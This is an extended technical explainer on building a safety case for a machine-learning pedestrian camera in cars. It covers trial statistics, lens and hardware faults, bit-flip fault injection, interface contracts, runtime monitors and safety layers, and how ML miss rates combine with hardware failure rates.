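A claim about encounters is hard to support for rare situations because trials include so few of them. If 2% of 3,000 trial encounters take place in fog, that is only 60 encounters. Even with no misses, they support only a claim that the miss rate in fog is below about 5%. Supporting a limit of 2 in 10,000 for each of 20 situations would take 300,000 encounters in total. A supplier will probably have to make its statistical claim for the ODD as a whole, and argue for the rarer situations with track tests, simulation and limits on use.

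### Learning from cars in service

A supplier can collect encounters much faster in shadow mode, where the camera runs in cars that people drive but doesn't control the brakes, so a miss puts nobody at extra risk. If 10,000 customers each drive for an hour a day, and a pedestrian steps out once every 10 hours of driving, the cars record 15,000 encounters in 15 days.

The pedestrian camera's misses are hard to notice because it gives no signal when it fails to detect someone. Salako and Muhammad describe an American field trial of vehicle warning systems that recorded vehicle data ten times a second along with video, which analysts reviewed afterwards. A second sensor could pick out moments for review in a trial of the pedestrian camera, but in fog it may miss the same people the camera does.

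Once the camera controls the brakes, engineers also have to work out what would have happened if the car had not braked. If the car brakes and nobody is hurt, the braking may have prevented a collision or may have been unnecessary. Salako and Muhammad suggest simulating the alternative from data recorded before the car braked, but their statistics don't account for the possibility that the simulation is wrong.

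The records should distinguish misses from false alarms. Salako and Muhammad studied a monitor that decides whether to intervene, and compared records that show the type of each failure with records that show only the total number. With no failures, both kinds of record gave the same confidence. After a single failure, an assessor using the detailed records could need about a thousand times as many further successes to restore the lost confidence as one using only the total. In one case, no number of successes could restore it. A total alone can therefore make a system look much better than the full evidence would, even when the assessor uses a conservative method.

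Zhao and colleagues also warn against using the falling rate of driver takeovers in automated cars as evidence of safety, though they consider such trends useful for planning.

After a software update, how much the old version's experience counts depends on how confident the assessor is that the new version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that gets an update after driving 69 million miles without a fatality, which is just enough to support their claim. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. At 99% certainty it needs another 19 million, and at 80% it needs 170 million, more than the old version needed from the start, because the assessor no longer has a prior belief about the new version itself, only the weaker belief that it is no worse than the old one.

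A camera supplier can strengthen that belief by comparing the two versions encounter by encounter, on recordings that the developers haven't used.

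## Hardware faults and degraded images that reach the ML model

Suppliers usually compare model versions using recordings from cameras in good working order. Most test pictures and trial encounters also come from such cameras, so the ML branch measures how often the model misses people when the equipment is working properly. The conventional branch estimates how often the equipment fails. Adding the two results gives the camera's overall miss rate only if every fault either detectably stops the camera or leaves the model's performance unchanged.

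Many faults do neither. Let k stand for a condition that makes the model worse without the camera reporting it, such as mist inside the lens. The probability of missing a pedestrian is then

$$P(\text{miss}) = P(\text{healthy})\,P(\text{miss} \mid \text{healthy}) + \sum_k P(k)\,P(\text{miss} \mid k)$$

The ML branch supplies P(miss | healthy) and the conventional branch supplies P(k), but neither normally supplies P(miss | k), the probability of a miss given fault k. Engineers can measure it by deliberately causing faults and checking what the model still detects. They have to test both defects that change the images and computing hardware faults that change the model's weights or intermediate values while the images are perfect.

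### When a camera defect changes the pictures

In *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, Ceccarelli and Secci (2020) listed how each part of a vehicle camera can fail, from the lens to the image processor. They had no reference data for rating the risk of each failure, so they altered street images from the KITTI dataset in 130 ways and ran six car detectors on them. The table gives the range of average precision for the four single-camera detectors.

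| Defect | Average over all patterns | Worst pattern |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86–89% | – |
| Dirt on the lens (36 patterns) | 84–88% | 74–78% |
| Broken or scratched lens (16 patterns) | 82–87% | 60–72% |
| Raindrops on the lens (5 patterns) | 67–74% | 21–41% |
| Colour fringes (4 patterns) | 10–31% | 1–14% |

Colour fringes are halos along the edges of objects. They appear when the image processor stops correcting for the way a lens bends different colours by different amounts.

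The appearance of a degraded image is a poor guide to how well the model will perform on it. Scattering 500 black pixels over each image lowered the detectors' scores by at most 4 percentage points, but none of the detectors scored above 60% on blurred images in which a person could still make out the cars.

A degraded image can also make a detector misjudge where an object is while still recognising it. The other two detectors compare pictures from a pair of cameras to place cars in three dimensions, and Ceccarelli and Secci altered the pictures from only one camera. With mild colour fringes, one detector's score for boxes in the picture fell from 90% to 80%, while its score for boxes in three-dimensional space fell from 58% to 2%. A supplier that checked only whether the detector still found people with a damaged camera could miss a failure like this.

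These figures can't serve as P(miss | k) for the pedestrian camera. The detectors date from 2016 to 2020, the test scored car detection, and the defects were simulated on clean images. Average precision also doesn't give the miss rate at the threshold the camera uses.

Ceccarelli and Secci also tested a complete driving program in a simulator, with 150 runs on clean images and 150 for each of 17 defects. The clean runs had 4 collisions, compared with 5 for one dead pixel and 6 for faint bands across the image. Strong blur, noise, condensation and a broken lens were among the worst defects. Some runs succeeded even with black images, because the car drove straight ahead and nothing was in the way. A camera that produces only black images can therefore pass a test that counts only collisions, if too few people step into the road.

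Newer work provides better tools for such tests. *Addressing Camera Sensors Faults in Vision-Based Navigation* (2025) simulates camera faults for spacecraft and includes masks for dust on the optics, broken pixels and broken lines. The toolkit from Possenti and colleagues, which has 94 routines for cameras, lidar and radar, also lets engineers make a fault last for a chosen run of frames and keep a crack or a patch of dirt in the same place throughout. They can deliver pictures 1, 2, 4 or 8 frames late, or repeat the last good picture as a frozen camera would. Because the toolkit records which fault affected each frame, they can measure how quickly a check detects the fault and how many people the model misses before then.

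The published examples only illustrate the faults, with one altered frame for each kind of sensor in each fault category and no detection scores. Possenti and colleagues haven't calibrated the severity levels against damaged sensors, so a "severe" crack may be milder or worse than a real one. They recommend treating results as "sensitivity evidence". An engineer could use the toolkit to find out whether a model performs better with blur than with condensation, but would need measurements from real cameras to work out a miss rate.

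The toolkit also alters images after the camera has processed them. In a real camera, noise reduction might hide part of a fault or change its pattern.

### When a hardware fault changes the model

A model's weights and intermediate values are stored in memory as bits, which radiation or an electrical disturbance can flip. Many models use 32-bit floating-point numbers, which have one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the fraction. Flipping a fraction bit changes the number slightly, but flipping the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies it by 2^128, so a weight of 0.1 becomes about 3 × 10^37. Later layers then pass on enormous values, and the model's output can become nonsense.

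In *Hardware faults that matter*, Qutub, Geissler and colleagues (2022) injected 50,000 random single-bit flips into the weights of three kinds of object detector and another 50,000 into their intermediate values. They counted an image as silently corrupted if the number of missed or false objects changed and the computer raised no numerical error. This happened for 1.5–4.2% of flips in weights and 0.4–1.8% of flips in intermediate values. Flips of the most harmful bits removed up to about 90% of the correct detections in some models, and YOLOv3 sometimes reported hundreds of objects that weren't there.

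Average precision overstated this damage for one detector and understated it for another. In one test of YOLOv3, average precision fell from 89.4% to 34.4% although only about 3% of pictures were corrupted, because the false objects had very high confidence scores. For Faster R-CNN, it changed by less than 0.1 points, yet 0.7% of pictures lost an average of a third of their correct detections.

The percentages apply once a flip has occurred, so engineers have to multiply them by the rate of flips. Suppose flips in the unprotected weights of the pedestrian camera's model occur at 1,000 FIT, or 1,000 per billion hours. If 4% of them corrupt the output, corrupted outputs occur at 40 FIT, which is four times the limit for all hardware faults that could violate an ASIL D safety goal. Engineers can get the flip rate from the FMEA, but they have to test the model to find the percentage of flips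 that corrupt its output.

#### Faults that stay

Qutub and colleagues removed each of these flips after one image. In a camera, a flip in a weight would usually last longer, because the software typically loads the weights once and reuses them. The model then makes errors in frame after frame, so requiring several frames to match gives much less protection.

Qutub and colleagues held single bits at 1 while YOLOv3 processed 126 frames of street video, about four seconds. They tested 1,000 such faults in the weights and 1,000 in the intermediate values, and counted a false object as persistent if it occupied roughly the same place in at least 10 of 15 frames. Of the faults in weights, 3% produced persistent false objects, after an adjustment for the bits they didn't test. Among faults in the highest exponent bit, 96% did, and the false objects covered more than 81% of the picture. Persistent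 misses were much rarer. This is somewhat reassuring for pedestrian safety, because a check can easily detect a false object that fills most of the picture, but a missed person leaves nothing in the output to check.

#### Eight-bit models and targeted searches

These results don't carry over directly to the pedestrian camera if its supplier has rounded the model to 8-bit integers. Flipping the highest bit of such a weight shifts it by half of its range, which may be harmful but can't produce a value like 3 × 10^37. *AFarePart* (2025) injects faults after rounding, as engineers should, but it concentrates on the lowest bits of the weights, where a flip changes the value least, so a supplier would still have to test all eight bits.

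Fault-injection tests can use random or targeted faults. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, searched the networks of a production driver-assistance system to find which bits to flip, and when, to do the most harm. They found about 30 times as many hazard-causing faults as the strongest existing method. Random injection is still the right way to estimate an average failure rate, because radiation flips bits at random. Targeted search is better for deciding which parts of the memory most need protection.

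### Limiting the range of intermediate values

Memory with error correction can repair single flips, but designers often protect only selected parts because of the cost, and it typically can't repair several flips in one word. Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested a cheaper addition that relies on harmful flips producing huge values:

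1. Engineers run the healthy model on many training pictures and record the smallest and largest values that each protected layer produces.
2. In service, the software compares every new value in those layers with these bounds.
3. If a value is out of bounds, the software replaces it, for example with zero, and can report a fault.

In tests on three image classifiers, out-of-bounds values accompanied about 99% or more of the silent corruptions. Setting those values to zero reduced silent corruption more than 50-fold for faults in weights and more than 38-fold for faults in intermediate values. In a separate test on traffic-camera pictures, two of the replacement methods prevented over 99% of the cases in which a weight fault made the model label a pedestrian as a car.

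Geissler and colleagues put detection and mitigation into a safety argument with the formula

$$P_{\text{loss}} = P_{\text{failure}}\,\big[(1-P_{\text{detection}}) + (1-P_{\text{mitigation}})\big]$$

With 99% detection and 98% mitigation, 3% of the harmful faults would remain, and the 40 FIT in the earlier example would fall to 1.2 FIT. Those rates may not hold for the pedestrian camera, because an object detector has to locate objects as well as name them. The method also can't detect a bit flip that leaves every value within bounds, and an 8-bit model may have many more harmful flips of that kind.

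The code that checks values against the bounds is ordinary software and belongs in the conventional part of the safety case, but the bounds themselves come from the training pictures. An unusual scene could produce a legitimate value outside them, which the software would erase. The ML team therefore has to show that the bounds don't harm recognition, and to derive new ones whenever it retrains the model.

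### Writing the interface contract

To be testable, each line of the interface contract needs a measurable property, a limit and a method of measurement. It also needs a maximum time for the camera to report that it has exceeded the limit.

The following contract for the pedestrian camera uses invented limits.

| Property | Limit | The conventional branch proves that | The ML branch proves that |
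|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Standard deviation of 4 brightness levels out of 256 | The image chip stays within the limit at 85 °C | The model meets its recall target with this much noise |
| Sharpness | Edges spread over at most 2 pixels | Focus stays within the limit after heat, vibration and ageing tests | The model meets its target at this blur |
| Blocked lens area | 3% of the picture | The camera cleans off or reports any larger blockage | The model meets its target wherever the blocked patches fall |
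| Calibration error | 1 pixel | The camera detects any larger drift | The model's boxes place people to within 35 cm at 20 metres |
| Frame delay | 50 milliseconds from exposure to model | The hot camera delivers every picture in time, or reports that it is late | Encounter tests succeed with pictures this late |
| Numerical agreement | Same detections as the tested model on 10,000 reference pictures | The chip, compiler and memory protection reproduce the tested model's results | The tested model meets its requirements |

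The ML team has to test the limits on the first three properties together, because the contract allows an image to be noisy, blurred and partly blocked at once.

The calibration line shows how the two branches can share one requirement. The camera must locate people to within 50 cm. At 20 metres, a one-pixel error in the camera's angle shifts the position by about 15 cm, which leaves 35 cm for errors in the model's boxes. If the calibration limit were two pixels, only 20 cm would be left for the model's errors, or little more than one pixel.

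Delay has a similar effect. A car at 50 km/h travels about 70 cm in 50 milliseconds, which is more than the position requirement allows. Ordinary code can correct for this using the car's speed, but only if the camera records the delay.

Numerical agreement addresses the computing hardware, which is the second half of the problem. According to Hawkins, ISO/PAS 8800 requires engineers to identify the differences between the development environment and the target hardware and to evaluate their effect on safety. Running the reference pictures meets much of this requirement for the design. It can't reveal a weight that flips a month later, so the camera also needs memory protection or a regular check that the stored weights haven't changed. With a check every minute, a flipped weight would stay in use for at most about a minute.

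The ML and hardware teams have to negotiate the limits. The ML team degrades one image property at a time until the model no longer meets its target, and the hardware team measures the worst value a fault-free camera can produce. If the model tolerates a noise level of 4 and a hot camera reaches 5, the supplier has to cool the image chip, retrain the model or lower the maximum temperature. Finding this out before both teams have finished their tests is much cheaper.

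### Rejecting pictures before they reach the model

The image-rejection step in Hawkins's road-sign example could enforce the contract's image-quality terms by keeping dark, noisy or damaged images from the model. It might check for dead pixels, among other signs of damage, and a rejection could put the vehicle into a safe state.

Hawkins describes this as a possibility and gives no thresholds or test results, so a supplier would have to work out the following details.

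The thresholds have to reflect what harms the model. Hawkins's list includes dead pixels, though 500 of them hardly affected the detectors from 2020, and omits colour fringes, which ruined every detector's results.

The step also needs its own error rates. At 30 frames a second, a camera produces 108,000 images an hour. If the step wrongly rejects 1 good image in 10,000, it will do so about 11 times an hour, and a car that stopped each time would be unusable and possibly dangerous. The vehicle therefore has to wait for several rejections in a row, which delays its reaction to a real fault.

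The safety case should also count rejected frames as misses, unless the vehicle has already stopped relying on the camera. Hawkins's model has to detect a stop sign in 95% of frames where one is within 80 metres. Suppose the step rejects half of those frames and the model succeeds in 95% of the rest. The model has met the target on the frames it received, but the vehicle got a correct detection in only 47.5% of those with a stop sign in range.

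Since the step comes before the model, it can't detect a bit flip in the weights.

### A worked example with dirt on the lens

Suppose the lens is too dirty for 2% of driving time, and the camera detects the dirt for 90% of that time. The vehicle then stops relying on the camera. For the remaining 0.2% of driving time, the camera keeps running and its recall per frame falls from 0.95 to 0.70. Average recall while the camera is in use is

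$$\frac{0.98 \times 0.95 + 0.002 \times 0.70}{0.982} \approx 0.9495$$

The dirt has reduced the average by 0.0005, which no ordinary road trial would reveal.

The effect on encounters is much larger. Suppose the camera confirms a pedestrian after at least 6 detections in 12 frames, as Pai's aircraft camera does for signs. The chance of missing a pedestrian then depends on whether the errors in different frames are independent:

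| | Clean lens | Undetected dirt |
|---|---|---|
| Frames missed | 5% | 30% |
| Pedestrians missed, if errors are independent | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 26 |
| Pedestrians missed, if the model detects a person in all frames or none | 1 in 20 | 3 in 10 |

A patch of dirt stays in one place, so the errors won't be independent, and the true figure for a dirty lens probably lies between 1 in 26 and 3 in 10.

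For a car that drives 400 hours a year, 0.2% is 48 minutes, which could be a single drive home on a salted winter road. If a pedestrian steps out in front of each of 10,000 such cars once every 10 hours, about 800 of these encounters a year happen with undetected dirt on the lens. Even if the cameras' errors are independent, they miss 31 of those pedestrians. In the 392,000 encounters with a clean lens, the expected number of misses is 0.2.

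Averaged over all these encounters, the miss rate is about 0.8 in 10,000, so the camera meets its requirement of fewer than 2 in 10,000. But during the dirty drive it misses at least 386 in 10,000, so the safety case should report the miss rate during undetected faults separately from the average. The safety case also has to include the 0.8 in 10,000 in the camera's total, and this is far more than the 0.1 in 10,000 that the earlier example allowed for hardware.

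The contract should limit how long dirt can go undetected, as well as how often. Suppose two cameras each detect dirt 90% of the time over many hour-long drives with a dirty lens. One misses the dirt for the whole of one drive in ten, while the other takes six minutes to detect it on every drive. The first camera leaves the driver unprotected for up to an hour at a time, compared with six minutes for the second.

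### Degradations nobody listed

The contract above does not cover colour. If the image processor stopped correcting colour fringes, each colour channel could still be sharp, and noise, blocked area, calibration, delay and numerical agreement could all stay within their limits. The camera would then satisfy the contract even though the model missed most of the people in front of it.

Engineers can add colour fringes to the list as a seventh defect, but they can't prove that the list is then complete. Even a complete list of single defects wouldn't cover combinations of them. Possenti and colleagues warn that these combinations can resemble ordinary clutter in a scene, so checks designed for single faults may miss them.

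Comparing an old camera with a new one can reveal some of the degradations that the contract leaves out. A supplier could mount a camera that has been on the road for five years beside a new one, run the same model on both, and record every pedestrian that only the new camera detects. If the old camera misses pedestrians this way but is within all the contract's limits, the contract's list of degradations is incomplete. This method finds a degradation only after it has developed in a customer's car, and only if the supplier gets that camera back.

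Retraining can also make a list out of date. On the same pictures with mild colour fringes, one of the 2020 detectors scored 56% and another 23%. A defect that hardly affected the old model may severely impair the new one, so each time the model changes, the supplier has to review which properties are on the list and what their limits are.

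## Conventional monitors around the ML part

A monitor is a separate, simpler function that checks the camera and its surroundings and makes the car slow down or stop when it detects a problem. It lets the safety case rely less on the ML evidence, much of which the supplier has to renew after each retraining. Nuclear power plants have protection systems of this kind, and an Adelard template by Bloomfield and colleagues applies the idea to ML sensors.

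### How a monitor reduces the burden

Suppose the camera is allowed to miss 2 pedestrians in 10,000 but misses up to 20, and a separate lidar check catches 90% of those misses in time. Together they miss at most 2 in 10,000. Showing with 95% confidence that the camera misses fewer than 20 in 10,000 takes about 1,500 encounters without a miss, compared with 15,000 to show that the camera alone meets the 2 in 10,000 limit. Showing with the same confidence that the lidar check catches at least 90% of the camera's misses takes 29 successes in 29 trials.

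How much testing the monitor saves depends on how engineers collect those 29 trials. Each trial has to be an encounter in which the model misses the pedestrian. If the model misses 20 pedestrians in 10,000 encounters, collecting 29 misses on the road would take about 14,500 encounters, which would cancel the saving. But if the lidar check works equally well whatever made the model miss someone, engineers can stage the trials with dummies on a test track. A monitor therefore reduces the testing needed only if its performance doesn't depend on which pedestrians the model misses.

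### The argument for a monitored sensor

The Adelard monitor argument has three sub-claims and a side claim:

- The ML sensor has the properties that the design still needs from it.
- The guards, which are the monitor's individual checks, detect when the system is leaving the region in which it can operate safely.
- The recovery action then brings the system back into that region.
- The side claim is that the sensor, guards and recovery action together meet the overall requirement.

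Most of the reasoning goes into the side claim, because all three sub-claims can be true even if it is false. For example, a car at 50 km/h needs about 14 metres to stop on a dry road, or 21 metres if the guard and brakes take half a second to react. A lidar guard that detects everyone within 18 metres could meet its specification, and the brakes could meet theirs, but the car would still hit a person standing in its path.

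Engineers also have to find a safe region that is easier to check than the model itself. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) describes simplicity as a key characteristic of monitors because it helps make them reliable. An industrial robot can avoid hitting people by comparing its braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle its laser detects. On a road, the same rule would stop the car for every object, since a simple laser signal doesn't distinguish a pedestrian from a moving vehicle. Ferreira and colleagues consider that rule too conservative for driving.

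### Environment, health and behaviour guards

Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish three kinds of guard. The image-quality checks and hardware self-tests described earlier can also act as guards.

| Guard | What it checks | Example for the pedestrian camera | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Whether the surroundings suit the model | A light sensor detects that the street is darker than the ODD allows | Bench tests at known light levels; recall tests near the limit |
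| Health | The model's internal state or the stability of its answers | Software slightly alters a picture several times and checks whether the model still finds the pedestrian | Recordings that show how often unstable answers accompany misses |
| Behaviour | Whether the outputs break known limits | A confirmed pedestrian vanishes from the middle of the road between two frames | Code review; tests on recorded and simulated movements |

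The light sensor is the easiest of these to assure, because a laboratory can measure exactly when it responds. Subtle changes in the surroundings, such as an unfamiliar style of street, are much harder to detect.

The health guard in the table uses attribution-based confidence. This method makes altered copies of a picture, mostly changing the features with the most influence on the model's answer, because altering every feature would take too long. The confidence score is the share of copies for which the model's answer stays the same. The method doesn't need access to the model's internals, which is convenient when the supplier retrains often. But a model can give the same wrong answer for every copy of an unfamiliar picture, so this guard can't replace an environment guard.

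A behaviour guard checks only the model's output, so it can detect that a previously reported pedestrian has vanished, but not that the model never detected someone. Bloomfield and colleagues raise a similar problem with unstable outputs. A tiny change in the image may change the model's output, and the guard will accept both outputs if each is within the permitted limits.

### Guards that use ML

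Bloomfield and colleagues keep ML out of the guards in their example. The safety case needs more confidence in the guards than in the sensor, and ML could make the guards impossible to verify.

Under the earlier allocation rule, a guard belongs in the ML part if it can fail its requirement even when its hardware and ordinary code meet their specifications. One example is a network that learns to report its own confidence. It outputs an answer P and a confidence c between 0 and 1. During training, the software scores the mixture

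$$cP + (1-c)T$$

where T is the correct answer. A low c moves the mixture towards the correct answer, so the network benefits from reporting low confidence when P is likely to be wrong. A penalty for low c stops it from doing so every time.

Because the resulting c is not a probability, engineers have to find a safe threshold by testing, and must repeat the tests whenever the model changes. The guard therefore needs representative data and trials, just as the model does. It may still catch many misses, but the safety case can't rely on a bench test alone to assure it, as it could for a conventional function.

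### Five sensors and a common cause

Designers can also compare several sensors. Suppose a car has five, each right 90% of the time, and acts on the majority verdict. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least three are right is

$$\sum_{i=3}^{5}\binom{5}{i}\,0.9^i\,0.1^{5-i}\approx 0.991$$

Now suppose that 2% of scenes defeat all five sensors, perhaps because none of the training data included people lying in the road. The majority can't be right more than 98% of the time, however many similar sensors the designers add. If each sensor is still right 90% of the time overall, the majority is right about 97.5% of the time, which means it is wrong nearly three times as often as in the first calculation.

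Even a modest correlation between two sensors' misses can make them miss the same object much more often. In one of the Adelard examples, two cameras each detect 85% of vehicles. If their misses are independent, both miss the same vehicle about 2% of the time. If their misses have a correlation of 0.3, this rises to 6%.

Bloomfield and colleagues explain that some shared causes of failure are worse than others. Rain may degrade every sensor, but the sensors are unlikely to all make the same error, so comparing their outputs can reveal the problem. But if a kind of object is missing from all the training data, the sensors may all fail to identify it and give the same wrong answer.

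The same problem affects the lidar check. If heavy rain causes half of the camera's misses and also prevents the lidar from detecting people, the check can catch at most half of the misses. That leaves at least 10 misses in 10,000, five times the requirement. Using a different kind of sensor and a separate computer helps, but engineers still have to test both sensors in the same bad conditions and include the measured dependence between their failures in the safety case.

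### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Many researchers have tried to build monitors that recognise inputs unlike the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* distinguishes three situations, using the example of a European car that reads traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD. A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the training data may contain too few examples of it. The model may also have failed to learn a sign that the data cover well. A monitor for unfamiliar inputs isn't designed to flag this third kind of sign, because the sign resembles the training data.

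*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) separates monitors that detect unfamiliar data from monitors that detect inputs the monitored model handles badly. It illustrates the distinction with a system that detects runways during landing. Unfamiliarity is at best a rough indicator of error, because a model can handle some unfamiliar inputs well and fail on ordinary ones.

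#### Unknown objects inside a box

*Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) presents PLUM, a method that checks each box a detector draws. PLUM measures how far the network's internal description of the object is from those of the known classes. It compares this distance only with distances for known objects in boxes of similar size, because box size affects the distance even for known objects. In one example, a detector labelled a giraffe as a horse with a confidence of 0.96, but PLUM ranked it among the least typical 0.2% of known objects.

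Researchers usually score such methods by AUROC, the probability that the method ranks a random unknown object as more suspicious than a random known one. PLUM scored 91.5% to 97.5% in four tests, where guessing would give 50%. It also limits the share of known objects it flags in each size group, provided the reference objects are statistically similar to those in service. Even with a 5% limit, a street scene with 20 detected objects would produce about one false alarm per image.

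These scores may overstate performance in a car. The known and unknown objects in this benchmark come from different photograph collections, so a method can score well partly by recognising the collection. Lee and colleagues checked for this effect with boxes that contain no object. They also cite an analysis in which an older method lost most of its advantage once both kinds of object came from the same collection.

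PLUM has a more basic limitation for the pedestrian camera. It checks only boxes that the detector has drawn, so it cannot flag a pedestrian the detector missed.

#### Predicting missed people

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes a monitor trained to predict whether a detector has missed anyone in a picture. The monitor compares the detector's internal features with a description of the picture from DINO, a general-purpose vision model. A large mismatch suggests that the detector missed someone, so the monitor rejects the picture.

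With every picture accepted, the detector found 64.3% of the people. With the monitor set to reject 5% of the good pictures, it found 84.5% of the people in the pictures that remained. In rain, snow and fog, the improvement was smaller, from 66.1% to 71.4%. Even with the monitor, the detector missed more than one person in seven in ordinary accepted pictures and more than one in four in bad weather.

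In the same experiment, unfamiliarity predicted misses poorly. On ordinary pictures, three methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs had an AUROC of 52.5% to 54.3%, barely better than guessing, while the trained monitor scored 92.9%. That monitor needs a second large network and must be trained on pictures with known misses, so it belongs in the ML part.

#### False alarms on the road

*TRIM* tests a similar monitor on lidar data from real driving. The monitor uses a small network to examine another network's internal activity over several frames. It has to flag each frame in which the detector missed a road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the car. Such misses occurred in 15% of the test frames.

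The last column below is calculated from the published rates and the number of frames.

| Faulty frames the monitor misses | Good frames it wrongly flags | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 27% |
| 10% | 64% | 20% |
| 5% | 76% | 18% |
| 1% | 92–95% | 16% |

Even at the first setting, the monitor would raise about 1,200 false alarms in the 50 minutes of test driving. At the second setting, an alarm raises the probability of a miss only from 15% to 20%. The detector's own confidence scores did worse than guessing, probably because crowded scenes contain both more missed objects and more objects detected with high confidence. *TRIM* presents the monitor as a source of extra information, not as a safety mechanism on its own.

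These results can't be compared directly because the sensors, data and definitions of an error differ. Ferreira and colleagues also report that several methods that did well in their original papers performed poorly in a later evaluation. For now, a supplier could reasonably use such monitors to choose recordings for review or to make the car drive more cautiously. The evidence doesn't support relying on one to catch 90% of missed pedestrians.

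### A verified safety layer that uses some ML

A lidar monitor without ML has the opposite problem, because it may stop the car unnecessarily. Perception Simplex, an earlier design, detects obstacles with a lidar and a geometric algorithm. Its designers proved that it detects any obstacle whose height y at distance x satisfies

$$y \ge kx+b$$

where k and b depend on the lidar and the algorithm. Engineers can use this limit to calculate a speed at which the car can always stop in time. If the ML misses an obstacle, the safety layer brakes to a full stop. But it doesn't know where the lanes are, so it may also stop for something beside the car's lane.

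Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, reduce these unnecessary stops by adding two links between the safety layer and the ML. The first sends the location of a missed obstacle to the ML planner, which can then plan a way round it. The safety layer checks the new plan and brakes if it isn't safe. The second link lets the safety layer use selected ML outputs, depending on how they relate to the ML obstacle detector:

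- Outputs of independent functions are allowed. Lane detection is independent because neither it nor obstacle detection uses the other's results.
- Outputs that feed into obstacle detection are not allowed, because one fault could then mislead both the ML detector and the safety layer.
- Outputs that depend on obstacle detection are excluded for now, because they would create a loop that the proof doesn't cover.

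#### What the proof covers

Let A = 1 mean that a fault reaches the final driving command, D = 1 that the ML obstacle detector is faulty, and B = 1 that lane detection is faulty. Bansal and colleagues prove that

$$P(A=1 \mid B=0,\ D=1)=0$$

If lane detection is right, a missed obstacle alone can't make the car drive unsafely. The planner link is also proven to always lead to a safe action, provided the safety layer's checks are sound and a safe action is available.

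If both ML functions fail, the new design is riskier than Perception Simplex but no riskier than having no safety layer. Suppose a lane fault reaches the driving command 20% of the time, an unchecked obstacle fault reaches it 90% of the time, and a lane fault misleads the safety layer 50% of the time. The probability of an unsafe command is then 20% with Perception Simplex, 56% with the new design and 92% with no safety layer.

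"Independent" here describes how information flows between the functions and doesn't mean their errors are statistically independent. In the main tests, both outputs came from one driving model using the same camera and lidar data. Low sun could affect both outputs, and the proof doesn't bound how often that happens.

Lane errors seem to introduce a failure mode that Perception Simplex does not have, although Bansal and colleagues say they introduce none. If lane detection wrongly places an obstacle in the next lane, the new safety layer only releases the accelerator, whereas Perception Simplex would have braked. A safety case for the new design therefore needs ML evidence about lane detection, including how often it fails together with obstacle detection.

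#### What the tests showed

Bansal and colleagues ran each configuration ten times in a simulator. They imitated a missed obstacle by replaying driving commands recorded on an empty road. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the car without a safety layer hit it every time, while the cars with Perception Simplex or the new design always stopped. When the obstacle was beside the lane, no car hit anything, but Perception Simplex completed only 1 of 10 runs, compared with 7 of 10 for the new design. In a separate test of the planner link, the car completed 29 of 39 runs. Nobody has yet tested the two links together.

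The proof also assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are either stationary or moving away from the car. A pedestrian stepping off the kerb may be doing neither. Lane information is less useful for people than for parked cars, because someone on the pavement can be in the car's lane a second later. Before using this design, the pedestrian camera's supplier would have to extend the proof to allow for how far a person can move while the car brakes.

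### When the recovery action is itself a hazard

The Adelard template lists four kinds of recovery action: correcting the vehicle's course, continuing at reduced speed or capability, pausing in a safe state, and abandoning the journey. Its example implements them in conventional software, so engineers can verify them by ordinary methods. Engineers still have to show that the action is safe in the surrounding traffic, because stopping may be sensible on a quiet street but dangerous on a level crossing or in front of a lorry.

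Suppose a guard wrongly stops the car once every 50 hours, and 1 in 2,000 of these stops causes a rear-end collision. Ten thousand cars that each drive 400 hours a year would have 40 such collisions a year. Suppose also that a pedestrian steps out in front of each car every 10 hours, and the camera misses 20 in 10,000 of them. If the guard catches 90% of these misses, it would catch 720 a year. The guard would probably be worth having, but the side claim has to include both the 40 collisions and the 720 catches.

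Raising the alarm threshold would reduce false stops but also miss more pedestrians. A graded response can help, such as slowing down after a weak warning and braking hard only after a strong one. The milder response must still leave enough distance to stop if the warning is right. Somebody might also trigger a guard deliberately, for instance by showing the camera a misleading image, so Bloomfield and colleagues include such attacks among the doubts that a safety case should address.

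## Joining the two parts into one claim about the sensor

With or without a monitor, the conventional branch gives the pedestrian camera's rate of hardware failures per hour, and the ML branch gives its probability of missing a pedestrian per encounter. These are the two main results. If the premises of the division hold, completing both branches shows that the camera meets its requirements. A vehicle maker also wants to know how often the camera will fail to report someone for any reason. Calculating this requires putting both results in a common unit and accounting for how long each failure lasts and what the vehicle does when the camera is wrong.

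### Failures per hour and misses per encounter

Suppose the camera is on a delivery van in a busy town, where it has to respond to ten pedestrians an hour. The model misses each of them with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the hardware has a dangerous, undetected failure once in 100 million hours. Multiplying the miss probability by the number of encounters turns it into an hourly rate, which engineers can add to the hardware rate:

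$$10^{-8} + 10 \times 10^{-4} \approx 10^{-3}$$

The camera therefore fails about once in 1,000 hours, and the hardware causes one in 100,000 of those failures. Making the hardware ten times more reliable would reduce the camera's failure rate by less than a thousandth of a percent, while halving the model's miss probability would almost halve it. On these figures, the next month of work should go into the model or a monitor for it.

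The difference is easy to overlook because the two results look equally good under the functional safety standard IEC 61508. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the standard's table of integrity levels. The strictest level, 4, corresponds to 1 to 10 dangerous failures per billion hours, or 1 to 10 failures per 100,000 demands. The van's hardware and its model both lie exactly on the boundary between levels 3 and 4.

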